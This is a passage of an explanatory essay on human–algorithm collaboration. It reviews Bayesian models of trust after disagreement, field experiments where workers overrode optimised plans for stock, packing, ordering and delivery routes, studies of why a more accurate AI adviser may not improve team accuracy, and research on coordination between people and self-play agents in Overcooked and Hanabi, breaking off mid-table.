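
Whether a disagreement should lower trust depends on how often each side is right when they disagree. Suppose a controller has to judge whether two aircraft will come too close, which has one right answer. Her new aid is equally likely to be a good one, right 90% of the time, or a poor one, right 60% of the time. If her mistakes and the aid's are independent, Bayes' rule gives these results after a single disagreement (the figures are invented):

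| Chance that her own answer is right, before seeing the aid's | Chance that the aid is right, given that they disagree | Chance that it is the good aid (50% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 71% | 48% |
| 75% | 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 25% | 30% |
| 95% | 14% | 25% |

A person who is nearly guessing should accept the aid's answer when it disagrees with hers, and trust the aid about as much as before. If she has good reason to be sure of her own answer, she should keep it and trust the aid much less. So the people who lost trust after confident disagreements were not irrational in principle.

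People misjudge the aid if they are too sure of their own answers. If the controller feels 95% sure but such answers are right only 75% of the time, then after one disagreement she will put the chance that she has the good aid at 25% when it should be 40%. Repeated disagreements compound the error. Lu and Yin's participants were in a similar position, since the popular answer was wrong in six of the 20 cases that people felt confident about.

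Now suppose there are four equally good plans for separating the two aircraft, and the controller has found one of them. The good aid recommends one of the four at random 90% of the time, and the poor aid does so 60% of the time. Otherwise, each recommends a bad plan. The good aid's plan will differ from hers 77.5% of the time and the poor aid's 85% of the time. After one disagreement, the chance that she has the good aid falls only from 50% to 48%. If there had been just one good plan, and she had found it, the chance would have fallen to 20%.

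When a person who satisfices disagrees with a machine that optimises, there are often several workable plans. Most of the experiments on trust used questions with one right answer, so they are only indirect evidence of how controllers react to a different but safe plan. The controllers in Ireland accepted more than half of the solutions that came from colleagues. If a controller judges an aid by how often it picks the turn she would have chosen, she is using a poor measure of its quality, and she would learn more by checking whether the route it recommends keeps the aircraft apart.

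## Are optimised plans better or worse after workers override them?

Workers who override optimised plans sometimes improve them and sometimes make them worse. The clearest field experiment found both effects at one chain of car-parts shops, where staff who overrode a computer's recommendations reduced profit by 5.77% overall but increased it on products whose sales were still growing. Across the field studies, overrides tend to help when workers have information that the plan lacks or deal with a cost that it leaves out. There is less evidence about when overrides hurt, because researchers rarely know why a worker rejected a particular recommendation.

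The experiments with air traffic controllers recorded how often controllers accepted advice, but not whether they were right to accept it. Shops, warehouses and delivery companies record profits and working time, so researchers can check whether overrides increase profits or save time, although these records are easy to misread.

### Measuring the value of an override

The value of an override is the difference between the worker's result and the result the plan would have produced in the same case. Nobody can observe the second result once the worker has overridden the plan. Comparing overridden plans with followed ones can mislead, because workers don't choose at random which plans to override.

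Suppose that 90 out of 100 packages are easy, and take 60 seconds each to pack in the box a program recommends. The other ten contain awkward items. They would take 150 seconds each in the recommended box, but the packer switches to a larger one and finishes in 120. (These numbers are invented.) The records show 60 seconds for the plans she followed and 120 for the ones she overrode, so her manager might think that overriding doubles the packing time. In fact it saves 30 seconds a package. The comparison adds together two different things:

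difference in the records = effect of overriding + difference between the packages

60 = −30 + 90

The same problem can make overrides look better than they are. A shop manager who orders extra stock of only her best-selling products will see high profits on those products, even if the extra stock lost money.

A company can solve the problem by deciding at random whether an override takes effect. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this at the online retailer Zalando in an experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries. Employees proposed changes to the computed prices, and the researchers blocked the changes for some products and allowed them for others, so both groups contained products that somebody had wanted to reprice. To limit the commercial risk, the researchers included only changes that an algorithm predicted would do worse than other changes. An experiment like this can show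 whether a company can identify bad overrides, but not whether overrides are bad on average.

### Car parts that merchants wanted to keep

Kesavan and Kushwaha report the car-parts experiment in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. The retailer's software recommended removing certain parts from certain stores. The merchants, who decide what the stores stock, could override the software and keep a part. For each part, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% or so of the stores and the merchants' decision in the rest. The data covered about 4,400 parts and 2,800 stores. Because each part appeared in both groups and the stores were assigned at random, the difference in profit between the groups is good evidence of what the merchants' decisions were worth.

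The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% on average, so the retailer would have earned more by removing the parts as recommended. But the overrides increased profit on parts in the growth stage of their life cycle and reduced it on mature and declining ones. This may be because a part for a recent car model sells slowly at first, when few of those cars have needed repairs. Software that relies on past sales would recommend removing the part, but a merchant can expect demand to rise. For an older part, the software has a long sales record, so the merchant's knowledge adds less. The experiment didn't measure the merchants' reasons, so it can't confirm this explanation.

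The gain on growing parts is also more certain than the average loss. It was statistically clear every time Kesavan and Kushwaha repeated their analysis under different assumptions, such as a higher or lower cost of holding stock, while the average loss was sometimes only marginally significant. In most of these checks, merchants gained between two and a half and four times as much on a growing part as they lost on a mature or declining one. They lost money overall because most of the parts the software recommended removing were no longer growing. With a ratio of three to one, they would have broken even if a quarter of those parts had been growing. The 5.77% loss therefore depends on this retailer's mix of products as well as its merchants' judgement. The retailer could do better than allowing all overrides or none by letting merchants override the software only for growing parts.

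### Boxes that were hard to pack

In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied packers at warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. To waste as little box space as possible, a program assigned items to boxes and set the order for packing them. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by using a larger box.

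Sun and colleagues explain that packers sometimes override the program because they have information it lacks and find a better solution, and sometimes because they are unable or unwilling to carry out its instructions exactly. Miller (2020) explains in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that a package may contain many items, or items with unusual shapes. A program that only counts wasted space can choose an arrangement that is very hard to pack.

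The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the program to recommend a larger box for those packages. They assigned orders at random to the old program or the new one. According to a summary by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), the experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018. For the packages that the new program targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

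The drop in switches probably doesn't account for all of the time saved. The new program prevented a switch in only about 6% of the targeted packages. For that alone to cut the average packing time by 4.5%, each prevented switch would have had to save nearly 80% of the average packing time. The larger box was probably also quicker for packers who would have used the smaller one anyway. If so, the original program was choosing boxes that were too tight even for packers who followed its instructions, and a manager who looked only at the overrides would have missed part of the problem.

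According to Miller, the new program could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, because shorter delays would save more than the extra packing material would cost. The program does worse on the original measure because it fills boxes less fully than before. The company's costs don't include some of the environmental harm from using more cardboard.

The experiment tested a change to the plan while letting packers in both groups switch boxes, so we don't know what would have happened if Alibaba had made them obey the original program. Banning overrides would have forced packers to struggle with the tightest boxes and stopped them from using solutions better than the program's.

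### Orders moved to quieter days

Computed plans can also leave out work that supermarket managers have to deal with. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, van Donselaar and colleagues analysed orders, deliveries and sales for 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets. An automated system designed to minimise costs advised managers what to order and when, but they consistently moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones.

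An invented example shows why this could be sensible. A system orders 100 cases for Tuesday and 300 for Friday. The staff can shelve 200 cases a day in normal hours, and each extra case costs $1 in overtime. If the manager moves 100 cases from Friday to Tuesday, she saves $100 in overtime. But holding those cases for three more days costs 5 cents per case per day, or $15 in total. A system that counts only the cost of holding stock would record her override as a $15 loss, although the store is $85 better off.

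Van Donselaar and colleagues inferred the supermarket managers' reasons from the pattern of their changes. The changes depended on features such as case size relative to average sales, available shelf space and how uncertain demand was. The researchers concluded that managers were accounting for the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from keeping shelves full, both of which the system ignored. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would give, but managers who moved orders purely out of habit would have had little reason to treat products differently according to these features.

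They then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and adjusted the automated orders in the same way. It spread the work more evenly over the week than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock. The method is based on management coefficients theory, which holds that experienced managers take the right things into account but do so inconsistently from one decision to the next. A formula fitted to many of their decisions can do better than the managers because it keeps their average response and removes much of the scatter. In terms of the bias–variance formula, their overrides had low bias but high variance.

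*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), an abstract of a talk about another field experiment, gives a less favourable account. Store managers postponed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it did not, which the abstract attributes to behavioural biases. Managers changed the timing of orders in both studies, so we can't judge an override by the change in timing alone. Postponing an order may save labour if it moves the work to a quiet day, but it loses sales if the shelf empties first.

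### Delivery drivers and the shortest route

Delivery companies commonly give couriers a computed route that minimises distance, time or fuel (IESE, 2025). Computing the route usually means solving a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every stop. Drivers often change these routes. The University of Waterloo's *Just Passing Through* quotes an Amazon blog post saying that drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops they can serve together.

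In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a competition to make computed routes more like those of experienced drivers. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data. Competitors received 6,112 routes that Amazon drivers had driven in five American cities in 2018, each rated high, medium or low in quality. The ratings took account of the driver's experience of the route, customer satisfaction, productivity and problems with deliveries. Competitors then predicted the order of stops on about 3,000 new routes, all of high quality. They were scored on how much their order differed from the driver's, with zero for an exact match.

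The winning team compared 1,107 highly rated routes with the shortest possible ones. Each stop belonged to a zone, and packages for the same zone usually seem to travel in the same bag. The University of Waterloo's *JPT Optimization* gives these averages, converted here into minutes:

| Route | Average travel time | Extra time over the shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 180.9 minutes | – |
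| Shortest that finishes each zone before starting the next | 187.3 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| Shortest that also visits the zones in the driver's order | 195.4 minutes | 14.5 minutes |
| The driver's own | 204.2 minutes | 23.3 minutes |

Good drivers' routes took 13% more travel time than necessary. But a driver who finishes one zone at a time can empty one bag, fold it away and open the next, while the shortest route may send her back to a bag she has already put aside. The routes averaged about 140 stops, so finishing each zone before the next adds less than three seconds of travel per stop. If it saves her more than that in looking for packages, she gets home sooner. All 23 minutes of extra travel would be worthwhile if the driver's order saved ten seconds a stop.

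Merchán and colleagues show how much room there is for such savings. Routes in the training data took 8.1 hours on average, of which drivers spent 3.6 hours travelling and 4.5 hours serving customers, so a program that minimises travel time optimises the smaller part of the day. The travel times in the table are also estimates, calculated from average times between stops, so they don't include the time a driver saves by avoiding a street blocked by a lorry.

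We can't tell from this how much the drivers' overrides helped or hurt, because Amazon did not release the routes its software had originally recommended. Nobody outside the company could see where a driver had changed one. The zones came from Amazon, and the winning team thought the broad shape of the routes probably did too, with drivers making local adjustments. Part of the 23 minutes may therefore come from Amazon's own planning.

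The competition's score doesn't measure quality either, because a competitor who found a better route than the driver's would have scored worse. The organisers had hoped for new methods, such as machine learning, that could outperform traditional optimisation, but the winners used traditional optimisation with added rules learned from the drivers' routes, such as visiting one zone before another. They looked for short routes that broke as few of these rules as possible. They scored 0.0248, and the team in second place scored 0.0353. Optimisation could evidently produce routes like the drivers' once it had the right constraints.

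To measure the economic impact of overrides, researchers need both the planned and the actual order of stops. *Learning from route plan deviations in last mile delivery*, published by Supply Chain Management Review, uses both from a soft-drink company, along with times, distances and delivery sizes, to predict when drivers will deviate and estimate the economic impact. These records are more useful than asking drivers what they prefer, since they may act differently. But a driver is most likely to abandon the plan on a day when it is going badly, so comparing days with and without deviations has the same flaw as the packing example.

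### When an override is likely to help

The merchants' success with growing products fits findings about forecasts at another large retailer. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers there improved on a model's predictions when there was little historical data or a lot of uncertainty, which is also when a fitted model is least reliable. Managers made predictions worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on sales might raise every forecast to avoid running out of stock, and leave the company to pay for what she can't sell.

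The value of an override also depends on how good the plan is. Columbia Business School's *Dealing Data* describes a company that let its sales force adjust list prices locally. Researchers calculated that if the company had used its existing information to compute a separate price for each market, profits could have been up to 27% higher than with local discretion. The salespeople were adjusting crude list prices, so even if they improved those, they might have made better prices worse. The 27% is an estimate, and the company had not tried the computed prices.

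A short experiment can also undervalue overrides that prevent rare disasters. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall pricing algorithms that offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of other products for a penny each, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Suppose that overrides cost a retailer $1,000 a week but prevent a $100,000 mistake in one week out of 50. On average they prevent $2,000 of losses a week, twice what they cost. But a two-week experiment would have only a 4% chance of including such a mistake, so its results would nearly always favour banning overrides.

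In 2026, Amazon warehouse managers were bypassing software that told them how to assign staff, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*. Some complained that it recommended staffing cuts after a brief slowdown in packages, which would mean that the software was responding to noise and the managers were correcting it. One questioned whether it accounted for some workers being much better suited than others to a physically demanding job. These claims come from the managers, who may also have been protecting their habits. Amazon planned to enforce the software's recommendations more strictly. If it does so in every warehouse at once, it will have no comparable warehouses left for measuring how much the overrides helped or hurt.

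## Can a more accurate adviser make the team less accurate?

A more accurate adviser can make the team less accurate if people rely on it less, or keep relying on it in cases where it now fails. Researchers have shown this in an online game and in simulations, but it is not the usual result. When online workers answered exam questions with help from one of two language models, those with the more accurate model gave more accurate answers.

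### Updates that surprise the user

A more accurate machine may not improve the team's decisions. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) explains why with a hypothetical case. A doctor has learned over a year that her software is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but whose mistakes are on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may now make worse decisions about them.

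The idea was tested with a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, because the correct answers were random, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares. If a player accepted Marvin's answer, she gained 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. She could instead have the correct answer computed for her, which earned her nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted his answer would break even on average.

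After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Players did better if the update only removed mistakes, so that Marvin now failed on small blue squares instead of all blue ones. If the update introduced new mistakes, players did worse than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn again when to trust Marvin.

A player who relies on outdated knowledge of Marvin's errors could lose most of her earnings. If she knows exactly where the old Marvin fails, she accepts the other 80% of its answers and averages 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the new Marvin fails on 15% of objects, all of them ones she used to accept. If she carries on as before, she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones for every 100 objects, and her average falls to 0.2 cents. Once she learns the new pattern, she can average 3.4 cents. So the harm is temporary if she gets feedback and the updates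 stop.

Ordinary training does little to prevent such surprises. Bansal and colleagues trained one model to predict deaths in hospital from 200 records and another from 5,000. The second was better at ranking patients by risk, but it was wrong in 60% of the cases that the first had got right. When they penalised new mistakes during training, they could avoid some of them with little loss of accuracy, but avoiding nearly all of them reduced accuracy more.

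### Training a machine for the team

A machine's accuracy may also be wasted if it comes in cases where nobody uses its answer. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a person who either accepts the machine's answer or solves the problem herself. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *b*, and solving the problem herself costs *k* in effort. If she is right with probability *a* when she does so, she should accept the machine's answer whenever its confidence is at least

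a − k/(1 + b)

For a person who is always right, with *k* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the threshold is 75%. Below that she solves the problem herself, so the machine's accuracy in those cases doesn't matter. A developer could give up some of it to make the machine more accurate in the cases where she accepts its answer.

The researchers trained two types of model on six datasets to maximise the team's expected payoff instead of the model's own accuracy. The expected payoff rose in ten of the 12 comparisons. But this measure depends on how much probability the model assigns to the right answer, so a model can raise it by becoming more confident in answers that were already right. When the researchers calculated the payoff from right and wrong answers instead, it fell in nine of the 12 comparisons, including all eight that used real data on matters such as credit and reoffending. No people took part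 in the experiments. The argument that the most accurate machine may not be the best teammate is sound, but these results don't show that developers can train a better teammate this way.

### When a confident person ignores the machine

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, add the effect of disagreement on reliance. Their model builds on experiments, including Lu and Yin's, in which people relied less on a machine that had contradicted them when they felt sure. It has two rules:

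- When the person is confident, she keeps her own answer.
- When she is unsure, she follows the machine with probability *r*, which equals the share of confident cases in which the machine agrees with her.

Let *s* be the share of cases in which she is confident. She is right with probability *h*<sub>1</sub> in those and *h*<sub>2</sub> in the others, and the machine is right with probability *m* when she is unsure. The team's accuracy is then

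s·h<sub>1</sub> + (1 − s)·[r·m + (1 − r)·h<sub>2</sub>]

In an invented example, a person answers questions that each have two possible answers. She is confident about half of them and gets 90% of those right, but only 60% of the rest, so she scores 75% alone. Machine A is right on 95% of the questions she is confident about and 85% of the others, and its errors are independent of hers. Machine B repeats her answer when she is confident and is right on 85% of the other questions.

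| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Right when she is confident | 95% | 90% |
| Right when she is unsure | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy alone | 90% | 87.5% |
| Agrees with her when she is confident | 86% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the team | 85.75% | 87.5% |

Machine A agrees with her when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of her confident cases. She therefore follows it in 86% of her unsure cases, and the team scores

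0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × (0.86 × 0.85 + 0.14 × 0.60) = 85.75%

The team with machine A does 4.25 points worse than machine A alone. It loses 2.5 of those points because she ignores the machine when she is confident, and the other 1.75 because she sometimes ignores it when she is unsure. Machine B avoids the second loss by never contradicting a confident answer. But a small drop in its accuracy on her unsure cases, from 85% to 81.5%, would eliminate its advantage.

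Machine A's extra accuracy does not make it the worse partner. If A were right in all of her confident cases, it would agree with her in 90% of them, and the team's score would rise to 86.25%. The team would still do better with machine B, because B repeats all of her mistakes, and in this model the team does better if the machine is wrong whenever she is confidently wrong.

### How much depends on the assumptions

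The second rule makes reliance fall by one percentage point for every point of disagreement. Lu and Yin's experiments support the direction of the effect but not this size. If reliance fell by only half a point for each point of disagreement, the team with machine A would score 86.6%, halving B's lead.

Lu and Yin found that past agreement no longer had a significant overall effect when people knew how accurate the machine was. Suppose that when the person is unsure, she follows machine A 90% of the time and machine B 87.5% of the time, matching each machine's overall accuracy. The team then scores 86.25% with A and 85.9% with B, so the more accurate machine again produces the better team score.

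The first rule is also extreme. When machine A contradicts a confident answer, A is right about 68% of the time, so she would be right more often if she gave way. If she gave way in 70% of these disagreements, the team would be as accurate with A as with B. A person who gets regular feedback might learn to do this.

### One model or two?

A developer might try to get both benefits from one machine by training it to agree with people when they are confident and to be accurate when they are unsure. Amin, Yin and Khanna prove a theorem about how these aims can conflict. Let *L*<sub>a</sub> measure the machine's disagreement with confident people and *L*<sub>c</sub> its errors when they are unsure. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce these losses. If a small adjustment reduces *L*<sub>a</sub> as quickly as possible, *L*<sub>c</sub> may rise, and the trade-off *T* is its rise for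 each unit by which *L*<sub>a</sub> falls:

T ≥ (q/κ) × (d<sub>c</sub>/d<sub>a</sub>) × (−cos φ)

Here *d*<sub>a</sub> and *d*<sub>c</sub> are the distances from the current parameters to the best ones for each aim, and φ is the angle between the directions in which the two losses rise fastest. The ratio *q* compares how sharply the two losses curve, and κ is 2*h*<sub>1</sub> − 1, or 0.8 in the example. As the model approaches its best possible agreement, *d*<sub>a</sub> shrinks towards zero and the trade-off grows without limit, provided the two losses still rise fastest in opposing directions.

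The theorem covers small changes to a simple kind of model, logistic regression. If both losses can fall together, cos φ is positive and the bound is not useful. The theorem also does not rule out a single model flexible enough to behave differently in the two kinds of case. Machine B is one such model, and it agrees perfectly with the confident person without losing accuracy elsewhere.

Amin, Yin and Khanna's remedy is to train two models, one to copy people's answers when they are confident and the other to be accurate when they are unsure. For each new case, the system shows the person the answer from whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't have to measure the person's own confidence. They prove that this works almost as well as choosing the model by the person's confidence, provided, among other conditions, that the copying model is the more confident one whenever the person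 is confident.

The first experiment used invented college applicants. Test scores mattered more for one group and school grades for the other. A single model saw only the scores and grades, but the pair also used each applicant's group to decide which model should answer, so part of the pair's advantage may have come from the extra information.

The second test used photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which they often confuse. The researchers had real people label 500 images, and used the results to simulate a person who is right 65.1% of the time:

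| Machine | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree with confident people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained for cases where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, with the more confident one answering | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The model trained for the team was about five points less accurate alone than the standard model, but its team was nearly two points more accurate. This is the clearest case in these results of a more accurate adviser making the team less accurate. The model trained only to agree brought the team's accuracy below the 65.1% that the person achieved alone.

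The team using the two-model system did best, but that system was also by far the most accurate on its own, so the result doesn't show that agreement was the reason. The team still did 7.5 points worse than the system alone, so on these figures the best choice would be to leave the person out.

The researchers also stopped training each model once it reached roughly human accuracy, so that the person would have something to contribute. They simulated every human decision with their own two rules, so the test can't show whether real people follow those rules. Someone might trust the system less if she discovered that it was built to agree with her when she felt sure.

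### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also use a machine badly by agreeing with it too readily. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use an example to show how valuable independent evidence can be. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Based on a flag from just one of them, the chance that a patient is ill is about 6.5%. If both flag her and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%.

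But if the doctor and the machine both relied on the same features of the same X-ray, the second flag may add nothing, in which case the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the two flags as independent will believe it is 83%, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues express the effect of a machine's advice as the value its new information would have if the person used it perfectly, minus the loss from her using it imperfectly. That value is never negative, because she could always ignore the advice. The team does worse than the person alone only when the loss is larger than the value. The researchers also argue that a more capable machine need not bring a larger share of new information. If it learns more by drawing at random from the same pool of facts, the share of its facts that she already knows stays about the same.

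Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when the mistake does harm. Suppose a person adds up her own evidence and the machine's as if they were independent, but multiplies the machine's by a weight *w*. Let *o* be the share of the machine's evidence that she already has. A weak enough machine makes her less accurate when

o > 1 − w/2

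If she gives the machine's evidence full weight, she can become less accurate when she already has more than half of it. In an example with invented numbers, she is right 76.0% of the time alone and already has 90% of the machine's evidence. With a machine that is right 59% of the time, their formula puts her accuracy at 75.4%. A better machine, right 65% of the time, lowers it to 75.1% because she counts more evidence twice. Her accuracy returns to 76.0% only when the machine is right about 74% of the time. A better machine can therefore make her less accurate, but in this example the loss is under one percentage point and both machines are much less accurate than she is.

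Reducing *w* would limit the damage, so some distrust can be useful. Machine B can also do harm, but for a different reason. Its agreement with the confident person contains no new information and doesn't change her answers, but if she takes it as confirmation, she may skip a check that would have caught a mistake.

### Better models and better teams

Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from ChatBench, an experiment with multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer, saw a response from one of two language models, assigned at random, and then gave a final answer. The analysis covered 2,199 answers from 315 workers, who were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with a language model's help.

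| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of workers using it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% |

The team with the more accurate model was more accurate than the other team, although the team with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone. The small difference between Llama and its team could easily be due to chance.

Correlation neglect can't explain the shortfall with GPT-4o. Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the models' evidence only 28.5% of the weight it deserved. At that weight, about 86% of a machine's evidence would have to overlap with a worker's before double counting could make her less accurate than she would be alone. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and even in mathematics it was only about 20%. Kong and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely, but they couldn't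 determine how far workers allowed for it.

A better explanation is that workers relied too little on GPT-4o. They followed it in about 70% of the cases where it disagreed with their first answer. A simulated rule that weighed their confidence against the model's usual accuracy on each question followed it in 92% of those cases and scored 87.7%. With Llama, the same kind of rule scored 1.4 points lower than real workers. Workers could read Llama's response and judge whether its reasoning made sense, whereas the rule used only their confidence and the model's usual accuracy.

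### Better than the person, worse than the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, people and machines together did significantly worse than whichever of them did better alone, and ChatBench fits this pattern. The reviewed experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so none used models released since.

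According to MIT Sloan (2024), combinations of people and machines often fell short in decision-making but showed more promise in creative work. They were also more likely to succeed when people working alone outperformed the machine alone.

Teams can be less accurate on average than their better partner and still more accurate than the person alone. In the example with machine A, the person scores 75%, the machine 90% and the team 85.75%. Giving her the machine adds 10.75 points to her score, but keeping her in charge loses 4.25 points compared with using the machine alone. The comparison with the person matters if a person must make the final decision, and the comparison with the machine matters if the machine could make it alone.

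In the same model, a team with a weaker machine can be more accurate than either of its members. Suppose a machine is right in 65% of the cases where the person is confident and 75% of those where she is unsure, averaging 70%. It agrees with her in 62% of the confident cases. The team then scores 79.65%, which is better than either of them alone, because she ignores the machine where it is worse than she is and often follows it where it is better. This team would count as a success in Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison, and the team with machine A would count as a failure even though it gives more right answers.

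More recent experiments don't all show a loss. In the 2026 trivia tournaments, where the AI agents still made many mistakes, expert players and agents did better together than either did alone.

### Whether satisficing is the cause

In these models, how the person reached her first answer doesn't affect the team's result if her accuracy and confidence are the same. She may have stopped at the first possibility that seemed good enough, or compared them all and made a mistake. Double counting can also happen without satisficing, since a person can carefully combine all the evidence and still misjudge how much of it is shared.

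A person who ignores the machine once she feels confident seems to be satisficing, with her confidence threshold as the aspiration level. But Bansal and colleagues derived their threshold for accepting the machine's answer by modelling a person who maximises her expected payoff, including the cost of effort. We can't tell from a threshold alone whether someone is satisficing or optimising, just as we couldn't from the acceptance price in the house sale.

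The difference between satisficing and optimising could matter more when a problem has several good answers. Suppose each of the person's confident cases has four equally good plans, and she finds one of them 90% of the time. A machine that always recommends a good plan in these cases, but picks one of the four at random, will match her choice only 22.5% of the time. If it is still right in 85% of her unsure cases, it scores 92.5% alone, which is higher than machine A's score. But Amin, Yin and Khanna's second rule implies that she will follow it in only 22.5% of her unsure cases, so the team will score about 78%.

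That would be a large loss from harmless disagreement, but the result depends on a rule that nobody has tested in this setting. The air traffic controllers in Ireland accepted more than half of the plans that differed from their own, but the researchers had promised them that every plan would work, and the person in the model can't know that.

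## What happens when person and machine must act together?

A machine that works very well with copies of itself can work badly with a person, because the best action for each depends on what the other will do. People can partly compensate by learning how the machine tends to act. They have less to compensate for if the machine has trained with models that imitate people or with a wide range of partners.

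A controller who rejects an advisory can still carry out her own plan and get its full value, but someone carrying a table with a robot needs the robot to go the same way. If the robot goes left around a pillar and the person goes right, the person's plan fails, even if it was a good one.

### A game with two good answers

Suppose two partners must each choose, without talking, between an intricate plan and a familiar rule. The table shows the points they earn together (the numbers are invented):

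| | Person follows the plan | Person follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Machine follows the plan | 10 | 2 |
| Machine follows the rule | 2 | 8 |

In self-play, a machine learns by acting with copies of itself. If the copies start by choosing at random, the plan earns 6 points on average and the rule earns 5, so training favours the plan. The more often the copies choose the plan, the more it earns, until they always choose it and score 10. Researchers call a shared habit like this a convention. If the same machine then works with a person who follows the rule, it earns 2 points instead of the 8 it would earn by following the rule too.

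If the partner follows the plan with probability p, the machine can expect 10p + 2(1 − p) points from the plan and 2p + 8(1 − p) from the rule, so the plan is better only if p is above 3/7, or about 43%. Although p is 1 among the copies, it may be close to zero among people, and a designer cannot find that out from the training score of 10 alone.

The person may be satisficing if she follows the rule because 8 points are enough for her, but an optimiser with an accurate estimate of p would follow it too. The team earns only 2 points because the machine was trained on a wrong assumption about its partner.

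Acting together also makes some otherwise harmless differences harmful. When a controller and her aid choose different plans from four equally good ones, nothing is lost, because only one plan is carried out. But if two partners must choose the same one of four plans, earning 10 points if they match and 2 if they don't, random choices will match a quarter of the time and earn 4 points on average.

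### Cooking with a stranger

Self-play has produced programs that can beat experts at competitive games such as Go. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why this success may not carry over to cooperation. A competitive program plans for its opponent's best reply, so a mistake by the opponent can only help it. In their example, the program expects 3 points and gets 7. A cooperative program plans for its partner's best move, so the partner's mistake hurts them both. In their cooperative example, the program expects 8 points and gets 1.

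The researchers tested the idea with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, earning 20 points for each soup. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, with 12 to 17 usable games for each kitchen. They trained two programs to imitate these players, each on a separate half of the data. One served as a training partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for a person in the tests.

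Agents that trained only with copies of themselves, or with a population of similar agents, scored very well together. When paired with a stand-in for a person, they struggled to match a program that simply imitated people. The agent that had trained with an imitation of people did much better.

The researchers then had 60 online workers play in all five kitchens, each with one of the three kinds of agent. The agent that had trained beside the imitation did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the rest. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the other agents' habits, which the stand-in could not do.

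Observations of the games suggest that people had to work around the self-play agents' habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually moved in only one direction for a given part of the task. People had no such preference, so the two often collided until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one.

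The most successful agent was also an optimiser, since its training maximised the score it earned with the imitation. It did better because its training partner was more like a person. But a poor model of people can do harm. A planning program that relied on one imitation got stuck in loops when the researchers tested it with the other imitation.

The imitation may instead have helped because it behaved more randomly, which exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because training with a population should also have provided variety but didn't solve the problem. However, they allowed that much more varied training might recover most of the lost performance.

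### Good scores with a disliked partner

In the card game Hanabi, two players try to stack cards of five colours in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees her partner's cards but not her own, and they may communicate only through a limited number of hints about colour or number. Partners therefore benefit greatly from agreeing on what a hint implies. Carroll and colleagues describe agents that learned to use a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess.

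*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when paired with each other. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected scores from earlier work, which used varying test conditions:

| Learned agent | With a copy of itself | With unfamiliar agents | With people |
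|---|---|---|---|
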